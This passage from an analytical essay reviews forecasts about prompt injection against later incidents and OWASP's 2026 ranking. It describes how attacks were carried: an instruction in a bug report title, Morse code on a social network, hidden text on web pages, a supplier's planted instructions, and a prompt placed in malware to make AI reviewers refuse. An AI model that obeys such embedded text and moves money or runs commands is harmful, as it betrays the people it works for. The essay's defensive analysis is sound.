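OWASP credits security teams with keeping the public count of prompt injection incidents low. Cyber Security News reported that OWASP's 2026 ranking drew on 7,714 AI-related incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. But incidents counted for only about 25% of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for about 75%, so prompt injection could come first with few recorded cases. Infosecurity Magazine reported that practitioners' opinions and recorded incidents agreed closely on the second-ranked risk, the disclosure of sensitive information.

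OWASP may be right that hard work by security teams explains the low count, but the argument needs a test, because otherwise any count, high or low, could be made to fit it. If the argument is correct, people without security teams should be suffering. OpenClaw's many users are a reasonable group to check, and no wave of confirmed injection thefts from them is publicly known. This isn't a clean test, because the model behind many of their agents may have caught malicious messages itself. Still, it offers little support for the idea that only professional defenders are preventing mass exploitation.

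### The rewards for warning

Forecasters also had reasons to warn early that were unrelated to the evidence. A security company that predicts an attack gets attention and perhaps customers. If the attack doesn't come, few people will remember the prediction, and the company can repeat it the next year. A company that told its customers not to worry just before a serious attack would find that mistake much harder to explain.

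Suppose that failing to warn of a real disaster is 100 times as bad for an analyst as raising a false alarm. The analyst is then better off warning whenever the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. An honest analyst could therefore issue warnings that turn out wrong 98 times in 100. Readers who hear the warning without a probability may think the disaster is likely.

Independent researchers with nothing to sell also have this incentive. They gain a reputation for foresight if an early warning comes true and lose little if it doesn't, especially if they are as open about past misses as Willison. Readers and journalists also pass on alarming forecasts more readily than dull ones.

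It is hard to tell how much these rewards distorted the forecasts. Schulhoff, who sells a course on AI security, and an executive at Proofpoint each made one of the better predictions. Forecasters could also easily have made the errors about money and criminals' alternatives in good faith, because security specialists spend much more time studying how to break into systems than how criminals get paid.

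### What the forecasters got right

The forecasters deserve credit for expecting the flaw to last, which was less obvious in 2023 than it seems now. Software companies fix most of the flaws that researchers report, programmers had learned to prevent SQL injection, and AI companies had strong commercial reasons to look for an equivalent remedy. A reader could reasonably have expected them to find one within a year or two. More than three years later, they have made attacks much harder but have not ruled them out.

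Forecasters were also right that prompt injection would become more dangerous as systems became able to do more. Both confirmed losses involved software that could run commands or move money. The same injections would have achieved little against a chatbot that could only reply. Practitioners now give this risk more weight. In OWASP's 2026 ranking, "excessive agency", which covers damage done by systems with too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third.

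Many forecasters also named text hidden in emails and web pages as the likely route. The scam page addressed to ad reviewers, Zscaler's fake sites and Barracuda's phishing email all used it. But both confirmed losses came from messages anyone could see. The Cline attacker put the instruction in the title of a bug report, and the Bankrbot thief posted Morse code on a social network. Hiding text matters when a person might read it first and become suspicious, but these systems acted on strangers' messages before anyone had looked. Forecasters were right to worry about text from strangers, but many of them focused on whether it was hidden.

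### What few of them expected

Forecasters usually expected a criminal to slip text into someone else's page. Hardly anyone predicted that site owners would plant most of the injections themselves, as was the case in the largest scan.

Search engine spam was a precedent for prompt injection. Walsh points out that 25 years ago, sites used white text on a white background to rank higher in search results. Site owners wrote one version of their own pages for people and another for the search engine, to attract visitors. Forecasters who took SQL injection as their model expected break-ins, but if they had thought of search engine spam, they might have expected a lot of self-promotion and a smaller amount of fraud. Greshake and colleagues came close to this prediction when they foresaw undisclosed advertising in chatbots' answers.

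The Alibaba Cloud case shows the same pattern with a supplier instead of a website. The developer who received the company's injection first suspected that someone had tampered with the connection, so they repeated the request with a program that verified the server's certificate, the digital proof of its identity, and found that it was valid. As The Hacker News observed, a valid certificate shows that a response came from the provider's systems, but not that an agent can safely follow the instructions in it. Much of the advice about prompt injection concerns untrusted strangers, but this text came from a company whose official tool the developer had chosen to use.

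AI ad reviewers were among the first targets, in December 2025, which few forecasters apart from Greshake and colleagues had expected of AI reviewers. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) described a similar tactic in malware. A hacking group known as UAC-0099 had put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyze code, presumably hoping that the forbidden subject would make a model refuse to continue.

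In hindsight, reviewers were an obvious place to start, because attacking them avoids most of the obstacles that Herley described. The attacker doesn't have to search for a target, since the scam or malware will go through review anyway. The hijacked system doesn't have to complete a series of difficult actions, because a single wrong verdict, or no verdict at all, is enough. The attacker also already has a way to use the result, such as a fraudulent shop that is ready for customers. And the operator can't protect the reviewer by keeping suspicious material away from it, because the reviewer's purpose is to read that material.
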